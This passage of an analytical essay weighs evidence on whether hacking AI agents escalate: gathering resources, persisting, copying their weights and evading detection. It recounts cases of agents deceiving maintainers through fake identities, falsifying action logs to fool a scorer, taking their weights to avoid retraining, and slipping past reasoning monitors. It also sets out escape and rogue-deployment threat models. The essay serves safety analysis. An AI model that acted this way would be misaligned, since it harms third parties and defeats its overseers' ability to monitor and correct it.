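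An unreliable connection to the victim's network gives the agent only a limited reason to copy its weights there. A copy inside the network could keep searching while the connection was down, but it would need the connection again to deliver the contract. If the job is only to wait for the contract and send it, a small program could do that without the model's weights.

Cheap hardware is unlikely to help an agent that has to steal something quickly. In the Anthropic study, the researchers themselves set up 15 Android TV boxes, at $55 each, to jointly run one model with 26 billion parameters. 量子位 reports that the boxes produced 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, per second. At that speed, 1,000 tokens of reasoning take 43 minutes, so an agent that needed that much for each step would not finish thinking through its second step during an hour-long theft. Zhou and Freeman likewise expect a population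 of agents on such devices to take days to double. Copying itself to these devices could suit an agent that aims to survive for years, but would hardly help one that needs a single file.

Handovers are easiest to justify in a long task, because they can save a fresh run from repeating work. They can also make other kinds of copying easier. In the Anthropic tests, the success rate for setting up the model rose from 45% to as much as 84% when each generation passed its troubleshooting notes to the next.

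### Looking for copies nobody ordered

If an agent copied its weights during an hour-long theft without being told to, the limited goal would not explain the copying well. More likely explanations would be a habit from training, a step in the harness, or some further goal. There is little sign of such copying so far. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, and neither account of the Hugging Face intrusion describes agents copying weights.

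Models have copied themselves in tests that gave them a reason to. The computer scientist Xudong Pan of Fudan University and colleagues tested 32 models, and 11 copied themselves after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", according to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). The models may have chosen copying themselves as the way to survive, but the prompts gave them the goal of surviving. A contract-stealing agent would have to work out for itself that it needed to survive, and then judge that making a copy was the best way to do so.

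*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) comes closer to testing whether agents copy themselves without a direct order. It placed 21 models in working situations where their aims might diverge from the user's, such as a threat of termination. Over half showed a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled replication. The study measures how often and how far a model "overuses" replication, which suggests that some copying was a normal part of the job. If so, the result is better evidence that agents make too many copies of themselves than that they try to escape. Excess copying would still be escalation for an operator, and it could be expensive.

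Air and colleagues also observed a small unprompted step in their own tests. They had told the agent to copy the model, and in some runs it chose to download the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine it was running on. Opus 4.6 did this most often.

The podcaster Robert Wiblin has discussed a METR report on models that might start unauthorised runs inside AI companies. He attributes the motive to training that rewards aggressive problem-solving. Such training could lead an agent to start extra runs when it is stuck, but it gives the agent less reason to copy its weights, unless more computing power would help it finish the task.

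In a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues, cited in the Palisade paper, Claude 3 Opus took its own weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate in a control condition was 0.5%, which shows that the behavior depended heavily on the model's expectations about what was going to happen to it. But a model that tries to escape retraining is protecting something that lasts beyond its current task, and an agent whose only goal is the contract has no reason to do that.

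## Avoiding detection by software and by people

A hidden account or an extra copy is useful to an agent only until somebody finds and removes it, so the agent has a reason to avoid detection. Reports of "evasion" cover three different behaviours, which don't all require the same amount of planning.

If the company's security software stops the agent from sending out the stolen contract and the agent tries another way, it is trying to get past a block. If it never finds the contract and gives its operator a forgery, it is misleading a grader, the person or system that decides whether it has succeeded. If an employee asks about a strange account and the agent poses as a technician and says the account is for routine maintenance, it is deceiving a person so that it can continue.

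An agent may get past a block without planning. Its action fails at once, and it can try alternatives until one works, without knowing who set up the block or why. Misleading a grader takes more foresight, because the agent has to guess what the grader will check. But training can directly teach an agent to mislead graders, since the agent is rewarded when it succeeds.

Unlike software, a suspicious employee gives no error message, so the agent has to work out what she believes, offer an explanation that fits what she can already see, and stay consistent with it in later messages. It does this to get access that it will use later. Deceiving people is therefore the strongest sign of planning, although a model could copy a single lie from records of human attacks. Planning is a better explanation than copying when the agent adapts its story to objections.

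### When hiding is part of the job

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people tried to use Claude for harmful purposes, including cyber operations. An agent working for such a person may have been told to hide, or may reasonably infer that it should, since most thieves want their thefts to go unnoticed. If it lies to the victim's staff, the victim can't tell from its own records whether anyone ordered the lie.

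Knowing whom an agent deceived helps show whether it was following orders. An operator may want the victim's staff misled, but hardly ever wants to be misled itself. An agent that forges the contract, or hides from its operator that it has created extra accounts, has almost certainly gone beyond its orders. This is also easier to judge in safety tests, because the testers know what they asked for.

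### One agent and a software maintainer

In July 2026, an agent in a British government test tried to trick volunteers into accepting malicious code. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two practice networks by running seven models on them in 122 runs. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that were outside the scope of the test and aimed at real people and organisations.

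Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none, but they had only 44 runs in total, an average of about nine each. A model that took such actions in a fifth of its runs would still have a 13% chance of taking none in nine runs.

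Most of the actions were part of one effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, in a run that lasted 34.5 hours according to Socket's *UK Cyber Test*. According to AISI's timeline, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found a project that it wrongly believed was connected to its task. It proposed a change containing malicious code, then used invented names to email both maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept.

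When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It then posed as an independent reviewer on a second account to vouch for the code, and thanked that reviewer from the first account. According to UK AISI's summary of the agent's reasoning, it planned to post the review a few minutes after the denial so that the two would not look coordinated. UK AISI adds that the agent edited its earlier activity to appear harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

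Fake reviewers are an old trick that may well appear in the model's training data, so the agent could have been imitating it. Imitation explains the response to the warning less well, because the agent adapted its denial, its edits and the timing of the review to what had just happened. This is good evidence of planning over a few steps.

The larger plan was poor. The agent had the wrong project, so success would probably not have helped it with the test. It had also worked around one of GitHub's network restrictions, and the resulting unusual traffic triggered AISI's security alert, which exposed everything the agent was trying to hide. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

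The agent had no instructions about whether to deceive people. Willison was not at all surprised that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. Those conditions explain how the agent could reach the maintainers, but not why it kept up the pretence after the warning. In some runs, a faulty prompt led agents to believe that they could not succeed within the rules. That is only part of the explanation, because UK AISI also saw out-of-scope actions in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

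AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If it thought the maintainers were characters in the exercise, its lies are weaker evidence that it would harm someone. They are still evidence of planning, because either way it had to predict how the maintainers would react.

A later study makes it less convincing to excuse the attacks as a mistaken belief that the targets were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put the model in simulated versions of the original test. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

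### Four incidents without a cover-up

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four earlier incidents in which Claude models entered real systems during hacking tests. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but the outside company that built the tests had misconfigured them. The prompts also set no limits on which systems the models could search.

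In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of the systems leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter its owner's live database.

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because it shared a name with the fictional target, even though the model knew the company was real. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. Stopping may have been luck, because the model usually continued when researchers reran it from points in the same transcript. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

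Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had acted recklessly and reasoned in a biased way. The model kept describing the internet as a simulation. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the original model had clearly recognised evidence of real systems in only about 1% of its actions.

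The researchers then reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the malicious package, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the internet might be real in 88% of the reruns, compared with 11% before, but still acted outside its sandbox about as often. An explicit statement that it had reached the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by the original route.

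Anthropic found no attempt to conceal any of this, although the agent that lied to the maintainers ran on the same model. The difference may be that a person had to approve the change on GitHub, whereas publishing on PyPI mainly required getting past sign-up checks, which the agent spent most of the run trying to do. Mythos 5 may deceive people when a person controls its next step and ignore them otherwise, though two cases are too few to establish this.

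The finding is also limited to evidence of the model's actions, and the model was less than fully open about its doubts. When researchers paused the transcript and asked whether its actions might cause real harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, compared with 27% when they described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic does not consider the effect large, but takes it as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when communicating with people.

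An agent can also escape detection without trying to. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake in July, when they described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept calling the internet a simulation. They withdrew that judgement in September. There is no evidence that Mythos 5 wrote its reasoning to mislead anyone, but biased reasoning can hide an attack from a trusting reader as effectively as a lie can.

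### What the OpenAI agents tried to hide

The agents that attacked Hugging Face gave much more thought to avoiding detection by software than by people. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents frequently reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both companies. In the examples the investigators saw, the agents did this when a check was about to stop their next move, and showed little interest in staying hidden for longer.

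At least a fifth of the agents were clearly interested in altering the records of their own actions. The reason they gave was always to mislead the automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read those records. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records, and as far as the investigators could tell, all of these were small-scale tests.

Agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people, and when they did, the reasoning was weak. Besides the harmless-sounding descriptions that agents gave to malicious changes, Wijk and colleagues mention an agent that considered keeping a method off the message board because a rush of other agents might lead the service's owners to fix the weakness. Another agent chose one stolen account over others because it looked more established and so seemed more likely to get a request approved. Both agents considered how others would respond, but neither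 kept up a false story over time.

These results could reflect a lack of opportunity as well as a lack of inclination. The agents were preoccupied with the scorer and seldom dealt with a person who could stop them. A little evidence suggests they were also less inclined to deceive people than AISI's agent was. One of them vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, and the three whose reactions to losing access to Hugging Face are known did not try to persuade anyone to restore it.

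Socket reports that AISI saw the deception of people as the largest difference between its own incident and those at OpenAI and Anthropic. This seems right as a description of what happened, but it is much less reliable as a comparison of the models' tendencies, because only AISI's agent had chosen an attack that needed a stranger's approval.

### Concealment that succeeds

Somebody noticed every case described here, so agents that hide well are missing from the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 agents go beyond their tasks and 20 of them carefully hide it. If investigators catch 90% of the agents that don't hide it and 10% of those that do, they will find 72 of the first group and two of the second. Under 3% of the known cases will involve careful concealment, although the true share is 20%.

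The distortion is probably worst in real intrusions, where investigators rarely have the agent's transcript. AISI had one, so it could reconstruct the second account's part in the deception. But a transcript helps only if somebody reads it, nobody has altered it, and the reader isn't misled by the agent's reasoning.

Often nobody reads an agent's transcripts in time. The out-of-scope activity at AISI began on 25 July, and general monitoring not designed to watch the test raised the alert on 28 July. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since scanned around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

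Anthropic had a larger gap, because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, left out a set of runs that also had internet access. One of those runs was the Opus 4.6 incident from January 2026, which the company didn't find until August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is fairly reassuring about open misbehaviour but less so about concealment, since a transcript that misleads Claude once may well mislead it again.

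The late discovery also illustrates why a period without known incidents is good evidence of safety only if someone would have noticed an incident. In a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR said it was confident partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without major incidents. An early version of that model had broken into outside systems two months before, and nobody yet knew. The break-in happened during a test, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use.

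New tests may be inconclusive because models may recognise them as tests. In simulations of the PyPI incident and similar cases, Anthropic found that two newer models took harmful or out-of-scope actions roughly 30% of the time, while Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts at one of the tasks. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models do better because of improved training or because they are aware of being tested.

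Investigators can estimate how much a search misses by planting examples of concealment among the transcripts. If the search finds 60 of 100 planted examples and six real ones, there are probably about ten real ones in total. The estimate holds only if real agents hide in the same ways as the planted examples. The search would miss an agent that used a method nobody had imagined, and the estimate would not account for it.

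## Which capabilities make escalation plausible

How much harm an undetected agent could do depends on what it can do besides hide. To acquire resources, persist, copy itself or evade detection, an agent must notice that the step would help, carry it out, keep the result working for days, and withstand people's attempts to undo it.

These abilities differ greatly in difficulty. An agent whose connection keeps dropping needs only one line of reasoning to see that a hidden account would help, and perhaps one action to create it. The account works until somebody checks the list of users. The agent then has to explain the account, replace it or manage without it, which is much harder than anything it has done so far.

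The table gives the best evidence available by December 2026 for each ability. "OpenAI's agents" refers to the agents that misused the company's package store and attacked Hugging Face.

| Behaviour | Noticing that it helps | Carrying it out | Keeping it working for days | Withstanding defenders | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring resources | Shown: OpenAI's agents sought credentials when blocked | Shown: they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers | Partly: an environment they hijacked on 9 July later served as a base | Not shown: Hugging Face shut them out | Earning money, passing identity checks, replacing lost access |
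| Persistence | Unclear: OpenAI has not published the reasoning behind the June account | Shown: the account, and a stolen signing key | Shown: the account lasted about eight days, and the key still worked after six | Partly: the account outlasted one security alert but not a later clean-up | Access that survives a determined search |
| Replication | Mostly in tests that gave the model a reason to survive | Shown in tests, on orders, against deliberately weak servers | Shown in a test: a worm with built-in copying spread on an isolated network over seven days | Not shown | Unordered copying of weights, defended targets, finding suitable hardware |
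| Evasion | Shown: agents looked for ways around checks, and one planned a fake review | Shown against software; the one sustained attempt on people failed | Partly: one agent used false identities during a 34.5-hour run | Not shown, though a success might go unnoticed | A false story that holds up under investigation |

The evidence is weakest on withstanding defenders. It is also incomplete on noticing, but an agent does not need that ability if training has given it the habit or the harness includes the step.

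METR reached a similar view in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. As METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises it, agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do.

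METR also tested the defences by having one of its researchers work inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same, because they have to write out their reasoning to solve difficult problems. This defence works only if someone monitors that reasoning, and an operator who uses an agent for theft would not want to do that to protect the victim.

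The July attack is broadly consistent with the limits METR found. The agents ran a large operation for days before OpenAI connected it to them, but they were not hiding from an active investigation, and they lost their access once Hugging Face responded. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so its spring findings do not set an upper limit on what agents could do in December.

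### What the operator supplies

Security researchers use the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" for a system that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without human help, at the level of a sophisticated criminal group or possibly an intelligence agency. To keep operating on its own, it would have to run its own computers, coordinate its copies, obtain money and computing power, avoid shutdown, and adapt as defences changed.

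An attack agent with an operator needs far fewer capabilities than one that must survive on its own, because the operator can pay for servers, supply a model account and restart the agent after defenders remove it. An agent sent to steal a contract could create a hidden account and collect spare passwords even if it couldn't survive a day on its own. Escalation during a theft therefore became plausible well before independent survival did.

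When operators make payments for an agent or restart it, they leave traces that investigators can follow. This gives some operators a reason to build agents that maintain themselves. If they succeed, the agent will have the abilities it would need to continue without its operator, even though the operator wanted those abilities only for concealment.

### Weak links and second chances

Suppose a theft requires five steps in a row: getting in, gaining higher permissions, creating a foothold, keeping it until someone signs the contract, and sending out the file. If each step independently has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Retries and additional agents can change this figure considerably.

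| Arrangement | Chance of completing all five steps |
|---|---|
| One agent, one attempt at each step | 33% |
| One agent, with one retry at each step | 82% |
| Three agents working separately | 70% |
| Three agents sharing whatever works | 96% |

Three agents that share what they find do better than three working separately, because separate agents must each complete the whole chain alone. Agents that share can use each other's passwords and footholds, so the group needs only one success at each step. The agents on OpenAI's message board benefited in this way. Real agents will do less well than the table suggests, because copies of one model tend to fail at the same things.

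A single weak step can also outweigh all this. If four steps each have a 95% chance of success and the fifth, satisfying a suspicious administrator, has a 10% chance, the whole attempt succeeds 8% of the time. Making the first four steps perfect would raise that only to 10%, while raising the fifth to 50% would bring it to 41%.

If failures at the weak step went unnoticed, the agent could keep trying until it got through, and its overall chance of success would approach 81%. But if each failure carried a 50% risk that the administrator ends the attack, even unlimited attempts would give the agent only an 18% chance of getting past the administrator (0.1/0.55) and a 15% chance of success overall.

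Retries help most with searching and with testing passwords when nobody monitors the attempts, and least with dealing with people. Most of the agents' actions against Hugging Face failed, but the attack still succeeded. An attack can't survive that many failures once someone is investigating the agent, so the weaknesses METR found in agents' stealth and ability to predict adversaries matter more than their average skill.

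### What a 27-hour time horizon means

METR's best-known measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model is estimated to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the longest horizon would grow about tenfold in a year, to roughly 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

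The pace has been hard to predict. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls a January forecast of a median horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and the forecast already seemed much too low. But the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the old test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The November figure is close to the original forecast, though it was measured on a different set of tasks.

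A time horizon measures a task by how long it would take a human, regardless of how long the model takes, so it leaves out some of what an intrusion requires. Waiting three weeks for someone to sign a contract might involve an hour of skilled work at the start and a few minutes at the end. By METR's measure that is a short task, but the agent has to keep its access for the full three weeks. Because keeping access also depends on whether anyone looks for the intrusion, a model with a two-hour horizon may keep it longer than a model with a 27-hour horizon, which could lose it on the first night.

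The test tasks also have no opponent. No defender changes a password after a failed attempt, and a model can try again without alerting anyone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents also do substantially worse when human assessors judge the work as a whole than when an automatic check scores it.

Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for those systems than tasks that take two minutes. A tenfold increase in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

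Progress is slower on tasks that need judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was borderline above METR's bar for designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it.

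The gap is larger in ordinary work, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the author and investor Naam (2026). Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate how long real tasks can be before models complete fewer than 80% of them. Faisal gives the figures as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, or about nine and six hours. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports tests of real work at the research group Epoch AI, where none of six leading models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

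These results should be applied to hacking with care, partly because Naam's comparison uses an 80% success rate, while METR's 27 hours refers to 50%. Breaking into a server is closer to METR's tasks than to office work, because the agent can tell at once whether it has got in. Avoiding suspicion is more like the judgment tasks, because the agent gets no signal when an analyst starts to watch it. Real-work results therefore probably understate how well agents break in, and checkable tests probably overstate how well they stay in undetected.

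The same problem affects forecasts of highly autonomous cyber-capable agents. Rough estimates that they would arrive in 2028–2030 were based on earlier doubling times of seven months for software tasks and eight for cyber tasks. With the newer 3.6-month figure, horizons would grow from 27 hours to a month of human work, about 160 hours, in roughly nine months instead of 18 to 21. The estimates would then look too late if task length were the main obstacle. But the newer figure comes from tasks without defenders, so it is weak evidence about the date if the main obstacle is withstanding them.

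### Models that anyone can download

Once a capable model's weights are public, people can run it without relying on a hosting company that could stop them. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit this risk by removing cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026.

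The remaining ability is clearer over several steps. A test score is not the chance of completing one stage of a real attack, but if it were, the predecessor, at 33%, would complete a five-stage attack 0.4% of the time. The newer model would complete it 61% of the time at its full score of 90.5%, and 35% of the time at 81%, its score without the material. Removing the material would nearly halve the model's success, but it would still succeed about 90 times as often as its predecessor.

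The test also measures only the ability to carry out an attack, not whether Kimi K3.1 Pro would notice that a foothold was useful or could keep one for a week. An operator can supply some of the abilities the model lacks through the harness, and can retrain it on the kind of material that Moonshot left out. Retraining can also remove refusals or make the agent more willing to exceed its task, without making it better at hacking.

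When a criminal runs an open model on rented machines, only the criminal has the transcripts. Few reports of escalation by open models would therefore be weak evidence that it was rare.

Defenders can download the same models and use them to find weaknesses before attackers do. This helps organisations that have the staff to fix what they find, but it does less for the small law firm that stores the contract, which may take months to fix a known fault. Strict limits on what any one account can reach would protect the firm better, since they still work when the intruder is an agent nobody can switch off.

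### How far July was from escape

In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes four things that people often conflate when they say an AI has "gone rogue": breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Agents have already broken into other people's systems and broken out of the environments meant to contain them. Sourbut says full escape and insider infiltration "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

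OpenAI's agents broke out by reaching the internet through the package store, and they broke into Hugging Face. A full escape would presumably leave an agent running where its developer could not stop it. That did not happen in July, because the agents depended on OpenAI to run their model. Infiltration would presumably mean an agent secretly working against an organisation that had given it trusted access. METR judged that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, which suggests that infiltration may be closer to happening than escape, since an agent inside an AI company already has hardware and access to a model.

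The distinction between breaking out and escaping is less useful for open models, because their weights are already outside any company's control. The more important question for these models is whether a copy can keep running when no person wants it to. In the Palisade tests, models copied themselves when told to, which demonstrated much of how an escape would work, but they did not face the resistance that an escaped agent would meet.

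Observers disagree about how alarming the July attack was. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, calls it the clearest warning so far that AI is approaching levels of agency and intelligence at which it may become catastrophically dangerous. Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, blames the design, calling it "spectacularly negligent" to give a language model hacking tools and let it run for days without monitoring. Other kinds of AI, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, plan in ways that don't carry this risk.

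A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) objects to the word "rogue", arguing that the agents in Anthropic's incidents did exactly what people had told them to do. The objection is somewhat convincing for those incidents, because the prompts set no limits on which systems to search. It is much less convincing for what happened in July, when the agents had identified their actions as going beyond their task.

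Negligence and growing ability are compatible explanations. Poor monitoring gave the agents time, but a model from a few years earlier would have accomplished little with it. Better monitoring would probably have ended the attack sooner, perhaps in June, without reducing the model's ability or tendency to start one.

The July attack was still far from an AI takeover, in which AI systems would gain control that people could not reverse. But the agents were pursuing a test score and had no use for survival, so the attack is weak evidence of how well they could survive. It sets only a lower bound on what such agents can do.

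Stopping the next attack depends on detecting it. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that AI developers moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer, but that methods for detecting a loss of control have not kept pace with agents' capabilities.

### What the safety frameworks measure

AI companies publish frameworks that say which abilities should trigger stronger safeguards. These documents treat replication, autonomy and instrumental reasoning quite differently.

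The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets formal thresholds for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It places autonomous replication, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards among its "research categories", which have no such thresholds. It defines replication to include surviving, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources, whether a person orders this or the model does it on its own initiative.

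Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* originally treated autonomous replication as a reason for stronger safeguards. The October 2024 revision shifted the emphasis to AI research and set a checkpoint for further testing when a model can do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model with a 27-hour horizon is far beyond that checkpoint. Anthropic expected that by November 2026 it would reach a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress. Naam criticises the company for saying so while making METR redact the most compelling evidence.

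Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closest to the theory of instrumental convergence. Its February 2025 edition defines levels of "instrumental reasoning" by whether a model understands its situation and can act stealthily enough to undermine human control if nobody adds safeguards. For the lower level, it proposes automated monitoring of the model's reasoning. The September 2025 edition adds procedures for models that could greatly speed up AI research and might also interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down.

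The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is voluntary and broader in scope. Companies that sign it must assess four systemic risks, one of which is loss of control. The code lists abilities such as evading oversight and self-replication among the sources of risk. It separately lists propensities, including lawlessness, power-seeking and collusion with other AI systems.

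An agent like the contract thief could create a hidden account and lie to an administrator even if it couldn't copy itself, speed up AI research or undermine a developer's control. A cybersecurity threshold might cover the break-in, but it wouldn't distinguish an agent that stops after taking the contract from one that goes on to attack a second company.

### Equal ability, different behaviour

A threshold based on ability alone can miss a large change in risk. Suppose two versions of a model both succeed in half of their attempts to break out of a sandbox. The first makes an attempt in 1 of every 100,000 runs, and the second, after further training on faulty tasks, in 1 of every 1,000. Both would get the same score on an ability test, but over a million runs the first would be expected to break out 5 times and the second 500 times.

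A different harness or different instructions could have a similar effect, again without changing the model's ability to break out when asked.

There is a good argument for judging a model's risk by what it can do. Developers can test ability by asking a model to do its best at a task, but they cannot easily show that it would never do the task unasked. A model may behave well because it recognises the test, and the next operator may give it harsher instructions. On this view, a company should design its safeguards as if any model able to do serious damage might attempt it.

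That is sensible before a model reaches the threshold. Afterwards, the threshold can't be used to tell models apart, because every new one is above it. Differences in risk then depend on how often models attempt harmful steps and how reliably the safeguards catch them. The frequency of attempts would hardly matter if the safeguards could stop a model that was always trying to escape, but the monitors that METR's researcher fooled were not that strong.

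An agent's propensity for rare behaviour is difficult to measure directly. If an agent goes out of bounds in 1 of every 10,000 runs, a study of 1,680 runs, the size of Instrumental Choices, has an 85% chance of containing no cases. Researchers would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of observing at least one. Real use provides far more runs and is less artificial than tests.

METR therefore gave little weight to propensity benchmarks in its Frontier Risk Report and relied more on incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* counts 44 incidents in which agents broke out of test environments, gained extra permissions, invented results or covered their tracks. METR rates each incident on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it did to avoid detection. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached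 or deceived people to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

This pattern fits the limited thief better than the fugitive. But we can't calculate a rate from 44 incidents, because nobody knows how many runs they came from or how many similar cases went unreported. Companies that look harder will also find more incidents, so the most careful developer could appear to have the worst models.

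METR therefore wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the most serious ones. The Decoder reports that these researchers would need to run the models involved, search the training data for similar behaviour, and ideally retrain models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. They would also ask whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Such work may take weeks or months, but a company can change a model's propensities with its next training run. This means a threshold on incidents would have to apply to each new version before investigators knew what caused the last incident.
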